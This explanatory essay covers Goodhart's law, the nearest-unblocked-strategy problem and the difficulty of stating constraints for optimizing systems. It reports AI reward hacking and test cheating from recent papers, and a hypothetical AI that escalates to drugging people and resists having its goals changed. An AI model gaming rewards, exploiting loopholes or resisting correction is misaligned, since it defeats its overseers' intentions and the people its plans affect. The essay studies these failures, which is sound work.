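Goodhart's law, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it by writing the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy. When the model omits an attribute, the true goal is V and the discrepancy is −wZ, which is large when an option does very badly on that attribute.

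Much depends on how often the discrepancy is enormous. A distribution with a heavy tail, such as a power law, produces extreme values much more often than a bell curve. Most savings from cutting corners might be modest, for example, while a rare fraud saves more than any honest scheme could. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out several cases in which the discrepancy is independent of the true value:

| True value | Discrepancy | What happens as selection becomes stricter |
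|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | Bell curve | True value keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | True value rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | True value rises, then falls back to that of a random option |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The measure becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Options with higher scores tend to have lower true values |

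Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the discrepancy between score and true value is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, selecting for extreme scores brings the expected true value back to the average. Almost every option with an extreme score got it through one huge discrepancy, so the score carries almost no information about the option's true value.

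The wind example assumes that Z is independent of the *stated score*, which is different from assuming that Z is independent of the *true value*. Choosing by the stated score therefore can't affect Z, however heavy Z's tail is.

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the true values follow a bell curve. The measure is exact for every option more than one standard deviation above or below the average. Options closer to the average get random errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero and have light tails, but the options with the highest scores are nearly all mediocre ones with large positive errors.

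The loss is greater when the worst options have the largest discrepancies. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, strict selection drives the true value to its minimum, and does so faster when the discrepancy has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected true value falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm whose designers had misjudged how strongly past content shapes a user's preferences. The designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal. Out of 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the one that did best on the measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple simulation isn't compelling evidence about real systems, though it shows that a measure can correlate highly with the true goal and still select a version far worse than the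 best.

There is limited evidence about how heavy the tails are in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, programs that score an AI's text during training, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. But the errors in such scores probably aren't independent of quality, and we can infer little from scores for text about how much a waste authority could save by fraud.

### Why this differs from the optimizer's curse

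Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated score should expect disappointment when the estimates contain random errors, even if each estimate is right on average.

Suppose three sites all have a true value of 0, and the analyst's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the authority should expect the chosen site to fall short of its estimate by 0.85. With a million such sites, the expected shortfall would be 4.86. Yet the authority has lost nothing by searching, because every site was worth the same.

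The disappointment is smaller when the sites' true values differ. If the three values are one standard deviation apart, it averages 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction (the original paper had 0.22). In that case, the analyst picks the best site 73% of the time.

An omitted attribute can cause a loss even when every estimate is perfect. The authority might know exactly how much a bribe would save. More careful measurement reduces the optimizer's curse, but it doesn't add honesty to the attributes being scored. Smith and Winkler propose adjusting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which move uncertain figures towards what the analyst expected beforehand. If this shrinks every score by the same proportion, the authority will have more realistic expectations but will still choose the bribe.

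### When a large search is harmless

If all the options a search generates are about equally good on the omitted attributes, the limit on the loss stays the same however many options there are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this for their robot. If the robot can't change the unmentioned attributes, and its score gives the other attributes the value the person would give them with the unmentioned ones at their present levels, every gain in the score is an equal gain in utility.

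A larger search also doesn't make the winner worse on the omitted attributes if they are independent of the stated score. But the winner is then only as good on those attributes as a typical option, so if a third of the computer's schemes are dishonest, the winner has a one-in-three chance of being dishonest. A positive correlation is better, because if honest schemes tend to have higher stated scores, a larger search is more likely to select an honest one.

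More searching can still help when the correlation is negative, under the conditions of the selection formula. The wr terms must sum to more than −1, the omitted attributes must have no minimum acceptable level, and the worst options must not bring enormous savings.

These conditions have to hold among the extreme options that a large search finds, so a correlation across ordinary options is weak evidence that they do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculate that, when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, a measure with a 0.99 correlation with the true goal may become counterproductive once people keep less than the top 14% of options. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Choosing the single best of a million options is far more selective than that. This is one argument for quantilizers, proposed systems that choose at random from a larger group of good options.

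Planners can't check the conditions by looking at their own past lists. If they always left out dishonest schemes, honesty will hardly vary on those lists, so they can't use its correlation with cost there to learn about the schemes they left out. They would have to examine the schemes the computer generates, and a random sample may not be enough. In the example where 1% of schemes are dishonest, a random sample of 100 would contain one dishonest scheme on average, while the 100 highest-scoring schemes out of a million would contain about 26.

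## Why does forbidding bad options one at a time keep failing?

When a search ranks a dishonest scheme first, the obvious response is to forbid it and search again. Dantzig did this with his diet program, and the next plan was usually about as bad. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described the problem in general terms in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. If designers penalize the option a system ranks first, the system may then rank first the most similar option that the penalty doesn't cover.

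### What happens after a ban

Suppose a computer finds five dishonest ways of building the waste plant at the junction. Savings are measured against the honest scheme, and £1 million is still worth 5 points.

| Scheme | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the residents nothing | £4.0m | 85 |
| Announce the plant deep inside a report on drainage | £3.8m | 84 |
| Put up a notice the day before building starts | £3.6m | 83 |
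| Bribe the council | £3.0m | 80 |
| Bribe the council through a consultant | £2.8m | 79 |
| Deal openly with everyone | – | 65 |

If the authority forbids the option of telling residents nothing, the computer recommends the drainage report. Hardly any resident will read it, and the scheme scores only one point less. The authority has to forbid all five higher-scoring schemes before the honest one wins. In general, a list of bans works only if it covers every unacceptable option that scores higher than the best acceptable one. A bigger search can keep finding such options, so the list may have to keep growing.

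In symbols, let U₁ be the system's original score and X the option that maximizes it. The designers dislike X, so they write a penalty P that is large for the options they have in mind and zero for everything else. The new score is

U₂ = U₁ − P

Now take an option X′ that is much like X but falls just outside the penalty. Since P(X′) = 0,

U₂(X′) = U₁(X′)

So X′ keeps its full score. Raising the penalty from 100 points to a million makes no difference, because the penalty doesn't apply to X′. And X′ is likely to score well, because it probably shares whatever made X score well. In the waste case, both schemes save money by keeping the residents uninformed. But the next-best option isn't always similar to the forbidden ones. Once the authority has forbidden all three ways of keeping residents uninformed, the computer proposes bribery.

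In Yudkowsky's account, a ban often seems to work at first because the system can't yet think of X′ and settles on something acceptable. The trouble returns when the system becomes more capable and can think of more options. He worries that developers under pressure to fix today's visible faults will take the initial lack of trouble as proof that they have succeeded.

### An AI told to make people happy

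Yudkowsky's main example is an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Then its programmers give it more computing power, and it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for giving people heroin.

| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Giving them cocaine |
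| Every drug on the official list of prohibited drugs | Inventing a drug that isn't on the list |
| The AI forcing any mind-altering drug on people | Building a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine doing so | Paying humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertising heroin so that people choose it |
| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Helping landladies with the rubbish again |

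All seems well until the AI becomes so capable that nobody can change its goals against its will. It then notices that it could alter people's brains so that they produce huge amounts of their own natural opiates.

The programmers in this story widen their bans several times, and one ban needs an exception so that psychiatric hospitals can keep working, so they are not especially careless. But each ban addresses the feature that the last plan made obvious, such as the substance, who gives it or whether people consent, and the next plan changes a different feature.

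Conditions in the story also favor them. For most of it, they see every bad plan before the AI carries it out, and the AI lets them change its goals. Yudkowsky accepts that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with people and never deceived them, but he wouldn't want to rely on that.

Banning one strategy can make another worth using. This happened in the early 1980s, when the bans were rule changes in a naval wargame. Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko helped him design fleets for the game. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships in the rear as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organizers changed the rules for 1982 so that swapping took time. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they closed. One of the new tricks was a ship that sank itself when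 damaged, so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

### When a ban does work

Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur when three conditions hold:

1. The system chooses options by their consequences, or searches in some other way that can lead it from a blocked option to a similar one that meets the same test.
2. The domain is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of the blocked option.
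3. The designers have not fully specified what they value in that domain.

In tic-tac-toe a ban works because the domain isn't rich. If designers forbid a program from playing in the centre, they can check that none of the other eight squares serves the same strategic purpose. Similarly, a planner who finds one of three sites unacceptable can cross it out and look at the other two.

Chess has too many possible moves for anyone to list all the good and bad ones. But a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't need an endless series of bans to tell it which final positions are good. Yudkowsky adds that bans might still fail with a primitive chess program. If its faulty reasoning kept moving the queen to the right edge of the board, banning that might only make it move the queen to the left edge.

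The waste authority's computer meets all three conditions. It picks schemes by their scores, there are countless ways to mislead residents, and the model has no column for open dealing. Adding that column would make most of the bans unnecessary, provided the authority could accurately measure open dealing in schemes it had never imagined. *Patch resistant*, a companion article, explains that a problem with this label may still have a solution. The label means that simple fixes will probably make the same difficulty reappear elsewhere.

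### Why the instruction sounds simple

People may feel that a sensible machine shouldn't need all these bans, and that they could just tell it to make people happy, but not in a bad way.

Yudkowsky explains this feeling with the word "poisonous". In molecular terms, the set of substances that are safe to eat has an extremely complicated boundary. People have compressed it into one word because poisoning matters to them, so substances seem to lie on a single scale from harmless to deadly. "Bad" compresses far more complexity, so "not in a bad way" is a short instruction only for a listener who already has the same concept.

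The same goes for "shabby" in the waste case. Most people would immediately call the drainage report and the notice put up a day early shabby, and they would probably recognize a sixth trick as shabby too. But they would find it hard to write a definition in advance that covered all the tricks.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that a machine with a complete concept of what people value would need only one instruction, but he claims that a few bans or a set of labelled examples are unlikely to convey that concept. Whether they do depends on how much the machine has already learned, and one trained on human writing may have learned a lot about poison and shabbiness. It would still have to apply these words correctly to the strange options that an extensive search finds, and people have left few examples of how to use the words for such options.

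### Lenders and soldiers

Human organizations sometimes respond to bans in the same way. Yudkowsky notes that when a profitable practice becomes illegal, people who expect no penalty for following only the letter of the law often switch to one that barely complies.

Military lending in the United States is a well-documented case. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Lending Act* explains that Congress passed the act to protect members of the armed forces from predatory loans. It capped the annual cost of certain credit at 36% and left the Department of Defense to decide which products to cover. The department's 2007 rule covered three. According to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB, these were:

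- payday loans of up to $2,000 for up to 91 days
- loans of up to 181 days secured on a car
- advances on tax refunds

All three had to be "closed-end", meaning the borrower takes a fixed sum and repays it on a schedule. The rule did not cover open lines of credit, which a customer can draw on repeatedly.

Some banks offered short advances on a customer's next pay deposit as lines of credit, which served the same purpose for borrowers as payday loans. In 2014, Banking Exchange's *CFPB finds some lenders outflank law* described $50 million of such advances to service members, typically at more than 300% a year. The usual fee was $10 for every $100, or about 304% a year if the borrower repays after 12 days. A 36% cap would allow a fee of about $1.18 for the same loan.

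These figures show expensive lending just outside the rule, but not how much of it moved there because of the rule, since some banks may have preferred lines of credit anyway. The Department of Defense still concluded that its list was too narrow, and in 2015 it adopted a definition of credit much closer to the broad, traditional one.

The case also weakens the claim that people rule out bad options without being told. The law's purpose was plain, yet some lenders still sold loans to soldiers at rates it was meant to prevent. A bank pays its staff to think of profitable products, so somebody will probably think of a loophole worth millions. A written rule may even make this easier, because staff can ask whether a product is legal instead of whether it is decent. Planners choosing among three sites have much less reason to look for loopholes, though they might behave more like the lenders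 if their pay depended on cutting costs.

### Would anyone build such a system?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied on the same page. He agreed that a system told to maximize something, with an improvised penalty for each bad solution, "looks totally doomed", so he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build one. He read the problem as an argument against giving an AI an explicitly defined goal. He argued that if people want something they can't define, they have to build a system that doesn't maximize a definition, and he expected reasonable researchers to work on such designs.

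Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano really disagreed about whether advanced AI systems will choose by consequences, or maximize anything at all over a rich set of options. He thought they would. He expected Christiano to say no and to point to "approval agents", AIs designed to take the actions that a human overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky thought such agents would probably turn out to maximize something too, once somebody worked out the design in detail. He also promised to make the article's conditions clearer.

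Developers now commonly train AI systems to maximize a score minus improvised penalties, a design Christiano thought nobody would choose. *SAGE* (2025) describes an AI that rewrites search queries. It learned to earn high scores by copying the original query, so its developers added a fixed penalty for copying. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) gives a scoring rule for a maths problem that subtracts 0.3 for reasoning in circles and 0.5 for leaving out the required answer box. These are small fixes for narrow tasks, while Christiano was discussing how to align far more capable systems.

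It can also work fairly well, as Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, found. They trained one AI to reply to counselling clients and another to write stories. A reward model that had learned from human preferences scored the results. Every five training steps, a separate AI looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour and could add one to a list of penalties. The score for each reply was then

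reward model's score − 0.5 × number of listed habits in the reply

When training used the reward model alone, its scores kept rising, but quality on an outside test eventually fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Late in training, average counselling quality was 3.84 on a six-point scale with the penalties and 3.39 without them. Average story quality was 60.8 out of 100 with the penalties and 56.0 without them.

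The list of 20 counselling penalties still looks a lot like Yudkowsky's story. Five of them, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, concern unrequested explanations of why an exercise works or why a symptom matters. An automatic check classified each one as different from the penalties already active. Baldo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, and the repeats could also have occurred because the program dropped penalties that no longer applied to any reply, which allowed old habits to return.

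The method helps because the search for new faults never ends, and because a few hundred long-winded practice replies do no harm. It can detect a habit only after the AI shows it. A waste authority could use the same method on draft schemes, as long as somebody recognized each dishonest scheme before the authority carried it out.

These results give some support to Yudkowsky's side of the exchange. The reward model had learned from psychologists' choices rather than from an explicit definition of good counselling. Even so, training pushed the AI towards whatever scored highest over a huge range of possible replies, and the AI developed bad habits.

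### Learning from the pattern of bans

The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed treating bans as evidence of what people want. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owner forbids it to break white vases, and next time it breaks a blue one. The owner then forbids it to break blue vases, then red ones, then mauve-turquoise ones. Armstrong suggested giving the robot all these bans and having it work out what they have in common, so that it stops breaking vases of any colour.

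Even a ban on breaking white vases requires some generalizing, because it has to apply in every room and every light. Armstrong hoped that an AI given a varied enough set of bans might infer quite different ones, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. He left open whether this was possible, and whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead.

One difficulty is that the same bans fit many rules. Bans on breaking vases of four different colours fit "don't break vases", "don't break anything fragile" and "don't break anything expensive". Because people can forbid only what they notice, every ban also fits a much worse rule, "don't let anyone notice", and adding more bans of the same kind can't rule it out.

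Even a good learned rule may fail when the search is large. Suppose it has a 99% chance of catching each dishonest scheme, including new ones, independently of the others. If ten dishonest schemes score higher than the best honest one, the chance that the rule misses at least one, and a dishonest scheme is chosen, is about 10%. With 1,000 such schemes, it is over 99.99%. Real errors are probably correlated, which would change these figures. A learned rule covers far more than a list of individual bans, but it still has to exclude nearly every high-scoring bad option.

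Some experiments come close to Armstrong's idea, and a few are encouraging. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers subtracted a fixed number of points whenever they detected an AI cheating during training on one kind of programming task. On other sets of programming problems, stronger penalties cut the rate of cheating from 38% to 15% and from 14% to 3%. The AI had apparently learned something broader than the tricks it lost points for. But cheating at programming is easier to define than shabby treatment of residents.

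*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) replaces separate bans with one learned correction. In one of its four simulations, an AI sets lockdown rules during a pandemic. Its score omits the political damage lockdowns cause, so it keeps strict rules even when few people are infected. The researchers compared its results with those of a more ordinary policy, recorded which were better, and trained a program to adjust the score to reflect those comparisons. Then they retrained the AI on the adjusted score and repeated the process.

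This matched or beat every alternative they tried in all four simulations. When they trained the AI for longer on the repaired scores, the results held up on the pandemic and traffic tasks but eventually got worse on the task of giving insulin to a diabetes patient. The comparisons also came from a formula that already included everything that mattered. Human judges might not have noticed what the original score left out.

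Baldo and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a system can learn from past bans. They paired replies that had triggered their penalties with good replies to the same clients, and added about 15,000 of these pairs to the 30,000 or so examples that had trained the reward model. Then they trained a counselling AI using only the new reward model. As before, quality rose and then fell while the score kept rising. When they ran their penalty program with the new reward model, most of the faults it found were different from the earlier ones, but it again listed over-explaining and asking several questions at once, even though the new reward model had been trained on thousands of examples of both.

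## Why is it hard to state the constraints in advance?

The waste authority wrote each of its bans after seeing a bad scheme. Even one limit that everybody accepts is hard to write down, so the authority would have difficulty listing all its limits before the computer starts searching.

### One rule in four versions

Suppose a hospital asks a computer for ways to shorten its waiting list for operations. One bad way is to delete patients' names without treating them. The managers write a rule against this, then revise it three times.

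| Version of the rule | What it wrongly forbids | What it wrongly permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody comes off the list until this hospital has operated on them. | Removing a patient who has recovered or had the operation elsewhere | Leaving new referrals in a drawer, so that patients never join the list |
| 2. Patients come off only after an operation or at their own request, and every referral joins the list within two days. | Removing a patient who has died | Frightening patients with exaggerated risks until they ask to come off |
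| 3. As version 2, but a surgeon may remove patients who can no longer have surgery, and staff may not discourage anyone from having it. | Telling a patient that physiotherapy would probably work just as well | Doing all the short, minor operations first while patients with cancer wait |
| 4. As version 3, but staff may give honest medical advice, and the hospital must operate on the most urgent patients first. | Fitting a minor operation into a spare half hour when every urgent one takes longer | Grading urgent patients as routine |

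The bans in the waste case failed because they were too narrow. These rules are both too narrow and too broad, and correcting one fault can cause the other. The managers let patients leave the list at their own request so that those who had recovered could do so, but this made it worthwhile to frighten the rest into leaving. The later versions of the rules also depend on words like "honest" and "urgent", which somebody has to interpret.

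Most hospital managers could follow the original instruction decently without any of these rules.

### Limits nobody has needed to put into words

Solon, who wrote laws for Athens in the early sixth century BC, reportedly set no penalty for killing one's father. When asked why, he said he hadn't thought anyone would do it. In another version, he said he hoped such a law was unnecessary.

People usually put a limit into words when somebody breaks it or proposes to, so they probably haven't stated one that no option they have considered has ever broken. Such a limit, unlike a forgotten objective, probably won't be on a master list either. The hospital's managers might find old complaints about deleted names, but probably none about a computer that telephones every patient each morning to ask whether they still want their operation, because no hospital ever had the staff to make those calls.

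Solon's admirers also argued that a law against an unheard-of crime would have put the idea into people's heads. The Romans expected somebody to commit it eventually, so they made it punishable by being sewn alive into a sack and thrown into the river. The worry about giving people ideas applies less to a program that will examine the option anyway. But the Roman approach works only for crimes the lawmaker can imagine.

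### Exceptions without end

Even when people have thought of a rule, they may be unable to state it completely, because a practical rule holds only under certain conditions and nobody can list them all. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called this the qualification problem. For example, a rowing boat will get someone across a river only if it has oars and rowlocks, if these are unbroken, if they fit each other, and so on.

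McCarthy (1980), in *Missionaries and Cannibals*, illustrates the problem with an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the missionaries get eaten if the cannibals outnumber them on either bank. McCarthy imagines giving this puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge or rule one out. Once the questioner forbids bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. When he hears the standard solution, he objects that the boat might leak or have no oars. After the questioner deals with that, the dunce suggests that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

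So the puzzle leaves out most of what is off limits and most of what has to go right for the intended plan to work. People seldom notice either omission. McCarthy didn't think adding probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they consider sea monsters, let alone estimate their probability.

McCarthy proposed circumscription, a method that formalizes the assumption that the known facts are the only relevant ones. As he explains in *The Need for Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, ordinary logic can't do this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. With circumscription, a program can conclude from the puzzle alone that there is no bridge, and withdraw the conclusion if somebody mentions one. McCarthy called the method a rule of conjecture, because a person at a real river should treat "there is no bridge" as a guess.

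Circumscription seems unlikely to protect the hospital. A program might assume that a plan is acceptable unless the known facts show something wrong with it, just as it assumes that a boat works. Without any facts about why hiding referrals in a drawer is wrong, it would conjecture that the plan is acceptable. It might instead assume that the only permitted methods are the ones the managers mentioned, but that would exclude every good idea they hadn't thought of, along with the drawer. Circumscription is a way of reasoning from background knowledge, which somebody still has to supply.

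### What contracts leave to courts and custom

Lawyers and economists have long studied contracts that don't cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on their work to compare the score that an AI maximizes to a contract. A complete contract would specify what each side owes the other in every possible circumstance. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete because it leaves out exceptions that both sides assume. The seller doesn't have to deliver if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, and the buyer doesn't have to pay for rotten peas.

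Some gaps in contracts arise because nobody thought of the circumstance. Others are deliberate, because a clause would cost too much to write or a court couldn't check whether anyone had broken it. The parties may also expect to know more later and prefer to settle the matter then.

Leaving gaps in a contract can be sensible. Suppose a clause costs £100 to draft and would prevent a £50,000 loss that has a one in 10,000 chance of happening. The clause would save £5 on average, so the parties leave it out. They could leave out 500 such clauses and expect to lose £2,500 in total, whereas drafting them all would cost £50,000. But this calculation assumes the losses happen by chance. A search program that can exploit any of the 500 gaps may exploit the same one every time if doing so raises its score. Closing that gap would have been worth £100 to the parties, but they could not have known which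 of the 500 it would be.

A partial list can even do harm. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on jobs where an employer can measure only some of the tasks. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. Similarly, a hospital that enforces only the limits it can easily check, such as a two-day limit for referrals, may draw effort away from those it can't.

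Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show how people cope with the gaps by borrowing an example from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to move boxes across a room that has no obstacles. Later, a vase of water stands in its path. The robot is scored only on the boxes it moves, so it knocks the vase over. A human mover whose contract mentioned only boxes would walk around the vase.

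The mover understands that her contract has an implied term about breakages. If she ignores it, she may have to pay for the vase, lose the job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. Courts and shared norms supply many such terms, and the contract can be short because both sides rely on them. Some of these terms protect the mover, who doesn't have to finish the job if the client locks her out.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing that background down for the robot would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. Asking people to spell it out has its own difficulties. In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes having students press friends and acquaintances to explain ordinary remarks. One woman mentioned that she'd had a flat tyre, and when a student asked what she meant, she called it a crazy question. When a man asked "How are you?",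 a student asked whether he meant health, money, school work or peace of mind, and the man went red and said he didn't give a damn.

Garfinkel concluded that people feel entitled to be understood without explaining themselves. The 23 students reported only 25 encounters, and managers would probably be more patient with an analyst than these people were with their friends. But a manager asked to define "honest" may still find the question silly and give a quick answer that leaves out most of what the word means.

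A more patient manager couldn't list every constraint either. Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks called this the "et cetera" problem. In *Sacks and Garfinkel, Early On*, Burns (2025) reports Sacks's observation that any description is incomplete and "could be indefinitely extended". Adding words can make a rule clearer, but someone then has to decide how those words apply. The encyclopedia entry *Ethnomethodology* (2017) describes Garfinkel's finding that people following written instructions to sort information into categories often had to rely on considerations the instructions didn't mention.

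### The same act in another setting

Even if the managers could list their limits, they would also have to say where each one applies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield vary the story of the vase to show how much this matters. In one version, the mover has a deadline and can't meet it without knocking the vase over. In a second, the boxes contain medical equipment that injured patients urgently need, and nobody cares about the vase. In a third, the patients still need the equipment, but the vase is sacred, and they believe that breaking it would anger the gods and make recovery less likely. A rule against breaking vases would be wrong in the second case, and a rule that medical emergencies come first may be wrong in the third.

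In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) studied a more everyday limit, the rule against jumping a queue. They analysed 301 people's answers on 25 reasons for jumping one at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. They suggest that a customer who wants a glass of tap water can usually go straight to the front, while one who wants to buy a soda can't, even if both would delay the queue equally.

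No simple rule that sorts cases into allowed and forbidden would explain participants' answers about jumping the queue, because they often disagreed with each other about a case. One such rule, that people can skip the queue if they don't want the main thing it is for, didn't explain the answers and would make a diabetic customer who urgently needs to buy something with sugar in it wait in line. Of the other questions the researchers asked, the one most closely related to people's verdicts was what would happen if everyone in the same situation jumped the queue. People can ask themselves this about a case they have never met, without a list of exceptions.

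Limits also change over time. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of Karli, who tells an AI agent not to share her medical records. She then gets married and says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. Later she has children and says it must tell them about her health conditions. Karli could hardly have listed these exceptions at the start, since she didn't yet have a husband or children.

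Olson and colleagues built a system that stores each such statement with its context and the time Karli made it. When statements conflict, the more cautious version of the system works as follows:

- A later permission creates an exception to an earlier, broader ban.
- A later ban cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission allowed.
- A narrow ban creates an exception to a broader permission, whichever came first.
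- If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban wins where they do.

These rules give consistent answers, but they can't determine what Karli meant. If she first asks the agent to tell her children about her health and later says "Do not share my medical records", the agent stops telling the children. She may have wanted that, or she may have thought it obvious that her children were still an exception.

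The designers must also decide what the agent may do when Karli has said nothing. Olson and colleagues suggest a default that forbids sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, and permits simple ones, such as walking. Somebody therefore has to judge which acts are sensitive, and a large search will produce acts that nobody has classified.

A chat program using the cautious version answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues, which were artificial and all about sharing people's likes and dislikes. The method can follow only one person's norms at a time, and it needs enough background knowledge to work out, for example, that a ban on discussing drinks covers juice. It also depends on people saying when they change their minds. If Karli and her husband separated without divorcing, he would still count as her husband, and the agent could keep telling him about her prescriptions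 until she said otherwise.

### Recognizing violations instead of listing them

People keep to their limits without consulting a list, so perhaps a machine doesn't need one either. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't fully put into words. Someone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. If a machine could recognize a shabby plan in the same way, the hospital wouldn't need any of the four versions of its rule.

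Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield similarly recommend that an AI predict whether a community would judge an action wrongful and, if so, count that against the action. They distinguish this from learning one person's preferences. A manager might prefer the plan with the drawer, but the community would still condemn it.

Having the machine learn the limits is a good answer to the problem of wording them. If it has learned enough, nobody has to think of every limit, finish every list of exceptions or write down all the background. But the machine must be able to detect violations in unfamiliar options and take them into account when it proposes plans.

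Awad and colleagues point out that written rules go wrong in unusual cases, but that systems trained on examples also go wrong when an exception is very unlike anything in the training set. Their own cases were about queues, which nearly everybody has stood in, and *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) uses similar stories to study language models as accounts of human moral judgement. Few people, though, have a settled reaction to something as unfamiliar as a computer that rings every patient each morning. If people disagree about such a plan, as they did about queues, the designers have to decide how many objections are enough to rule it out.

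The machine also has to predict what a plan would do. A proposal to "revise the urgency criteria in line with capacity" would make some patients with cancer wait longer, but readers have to work that out because the wording sounds routine. People often miss such effects, so a machine that only matched their first reactions would miss them too.

Finally, recognition has to govern the search. A machine might correctly say that hiding referrals is wrong when somebody asks, and still propose it because that judgement plays no part in how it ranks plans. Suppose the hospital's program does use its judgement, by scoring each plan as

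names off the list − W × p

Here p is the program's estimate of the probability that the community would judge the plan wrongful, and W is the size of the penalty, which starts at 500.

| Plan | Fewer names on the list | p | Score if W = 500 | Score if W = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an extra operating session | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide referrals in a drawer | 400 | 0.9 | −50 | −4,100 |
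| Quietly regrade urgent patients | 400 | 0.5 | 150 | −2,100 |
| Share operating theatres with a hospital abroad | 400 | 0.1 | 350 | −100 |

With the smaller penalty, the program rejects the drawer. But it ranks regrading above the extra session, even though it estimates an even chance that regrading is wrongful. If nobody had thought of sharing theatres, it would recommend regrading. The larger penalty prevents this, but it also puts sharing theatres below the extra session. Sharing may be a decent plan that looks slightly suspicious only because it is unusual. Changing W reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the program needs better estimates of p, especially for unusual plans with high scores.

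The program must also apply these estimates to every plan it might choose. If it compares plans only by the number of names and then checks only the one it picks, the managers must again reject bad plans one at a time. A system's ability to recognize a violation when asked is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid one when it plans.

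## Do current AI systems keep to limits nobody stated?

A language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human writing. People who write about planning permission rarely suggest bribing the council, so a model that imitates them should rarely suggest it either. But developers then train the model further by rewarding answers that score well, and users may have it generate and compare many plans. Both steps favour whatever scores well, which can include dishonest plans.

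A formula shows how reward can undo what a model learned from human writing. A common form of reward training also penalizes the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The training then aims for a model in which

new chance of an answer = old chance × e^(reward / β) ÷ a constant

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the constant makes the chances add up to 1. Suppose a model originally proposes a dishonest scheme once in 1,000 attempts. Suppose also that all honest schemes get the same reward, and that the reward for dishonest ones is higher or lower by a fixed amount.

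| Extra reward for a dishonest scheme, divided by β | Chance of a dishonest scheme after training |
|---|---|
| −5 | about 1 in 150,000 |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 10 | 96% |

*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) proves that the higher the average reward of a typical set of answers from an aligned model, the less likely the model was to give those answers before alignment. A strong reward can therefore lead a model to give answers that were rare when it only imitated human writing.

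Whether training brings out dishonest proposals depends on what it rewards. If human raters mark down a proposal to bribe the council, training makes such proposals even rarer. If a program checks only whether the AI finished its task, training may make such proposals more common. Developers can use both kinds of reward on the same model, so only experiments can show what that model will do.

### Many requests, one answer

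Reward training also tends to make a model's answers more alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues give the example of asking twice for a joke about coffee and getting the same joke. They blame alignment training, the stage in which developers try to make a model helpful and harmless. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* describes a similar loss of variety when researchers use models to simulate a population. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to choose among options that were supposed to be equally likely, and more than 94% of calls gave the same option.

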